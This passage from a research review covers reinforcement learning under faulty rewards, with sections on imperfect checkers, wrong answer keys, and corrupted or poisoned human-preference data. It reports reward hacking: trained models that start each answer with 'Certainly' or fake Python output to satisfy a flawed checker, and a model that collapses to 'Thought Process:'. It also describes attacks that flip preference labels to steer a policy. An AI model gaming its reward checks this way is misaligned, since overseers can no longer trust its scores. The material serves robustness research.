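In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which they could always compute the true answer. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. False acceptances did more damage. When the checker accepted every response containing "Certainly", a model learned to begin with that word. Soon nearly all its responses earned the same reward, so it had little left to learn from. When the keyword was "python", it learned to write Python-like code and make up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6%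 for "python", compared with 85.6% for a correct checker.

Training could collapse even when the checker at first accepted very few wrong responses, so the initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. As with the shower, the learner's behaviour determined how many of its rewards were false. Real checkers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the language model judge tended to approve generic opening phrases, and eventually 94% of the trained model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

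In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answer keys grew. Earlier experiments had suggested that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong keys, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys in that data were correct, and removed them before measuring accuracy. With every key wrong, the model's average training reward was 149% higher than with clean data, because the model already tended to make the mistakes that the keys rewarded.

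The evidence on moderate error rates is mixed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer. With up to 30% of keys wrong, test results stayed close to those of clean training in most of the seven combinations of model and subject. The two papers differ less than their titles suggest, since Zhu and Kang's loss at 10% was only 1.5%.

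*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answer keys that the model sometimes matches from those it never matches. Training reinforces a wrong answer only if the model produces it, so a key the model never matches only makes the question useless for training. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Zhu and Kang trained on random keys, which a model should rarely match, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

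### Contaminated preference data

Much training relies on people's preferences instead of a checker. A person compares two responses, and the learner receives only a label marking the preferred one. A false label therefore can't be arbitrarily large, unlike a false reward. If 60 out of 100 people prefer response A to response B, an adversary must flip 11 labels to reverse the majority.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gave what they describe as the first provable guarantees for this problem. In their model, an attacker inspects a data set of N comparisons between pairs of trajectories and changes up to εN of the comparisons, including the trajectories themselves. They call this Huber contamination, but it is strong contamination, because the attacker reads the records before choosing which to change.

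The method assumes that a person prefers trajectory 1 to trajectory 0 with probability σ(r₁ − r₀), where r₁ and r₀ are their total rewards and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance. To estimate the rewards, the learner alternates between two steps:

1. It keeps the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that its current estimate makes most likely.
2. It fits a new estimate to those comparisons alone.

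It stops when the fit hardly improves, then passes the estimated rewards to a corruption-robust offline learning method. If the attacker may have altered trajectories, it first filters out suspicious ones.

The loss from corruption depends on how well the data cover the environment. With good coverage in every direction, it is of order ε·exp(√log(1/ε)), which is nearly linear for very small ε. At ε = 1% this is about 0.086, only slightly below √ε = 0.1. Under two weaker coverage conditions, the rates are √ε and ε^{1/4}. These rates leave out other factors, which are large. With ten features and ten steps, the √ε bound is about 316 at ε = 1%, ignoring constants, while the paper's assumptions keep every total reward below about 32.

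Later papers extended the theory to direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the labels without estimating rewards first. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) covers both approaches when an adversary inspects the data before corrupting a fraction of the labels. *SquareχPO* (2025) and *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025) use Huber contamination of the labels. All three combine corruption with privacy protection, which randomly flips labels so that nobody can be sure how any one person answered.

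It matters whether labels are corrupted before or after privacy protection flips them. Flipping each label with probability 25%, for example, halves the average difference between the two possible answers. Because the flip probability is known, the learner can double its estimate to compensate. Flipping also halves the effect of false labels inserted beforehand, so the doubling only restores their original effect, whereas false labels inserted afterwards end up counting twice.

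*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how many false comparisons it takes to make the learner adopt a policy of the attacker's choice. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), that analysis shows that an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them. The later paper studies an attacker who flips existing labels, and notes that a flip's effect on the final policy is indirect and hard to predict.

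### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The strong contamination model is often too pessimistic for accidental faults. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B. If 40% of the labels are flipped at random, 54% will still favour A, so enough data will show that most people prefer A. An adversary who chooses which 40% to flip can reduce A's share to 30%. An adversary that controls the timing of faults can also target a rare state-action pair, which a random sensor fault does not do.

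Preparing for the worst case also reduces accuracy, since a trimmed mean can discard rare but genuine rewards. If the fault is well understood, a learner can do much better. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models the checker as a source of random errors with fixed rates and corrects the training for them. For example, if the false positive rate ρ⁺ and the false negative rate ρ⁻ are known, replacing each reward r by (r − ρ⁺)/(1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) gives correct responses an expected reward of exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, so no error of order √ε remains.

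This approach relies on a description of the fault that may be wrong. Zhu and Kang gave one of Cai and colleagues' corrections the true error rate, but it still brought no consistent improvement when half the answer keys were wrong. The correction assumes independent errors, whereas a wrong key affects every response to its question. A worst-case guarantee holds whether the false rewards are random, correlated or adversarial, as long as their share stays within the budget.

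Accidental faults can also have the effect of an attack. Everitt and colleagues observe that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the learner prefers, which would be very unlikely if the faults fell at random. The learner finds these states because it searches for high rewards. This is a good reason to distrust average-case assumptions, but the same search can also push the share of corrupted rewards past the contamination budget. In one of Egashira and colleagues' tests, the checker accepted answers that were only approximately right, and by about the fiftieth training step it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model gave.
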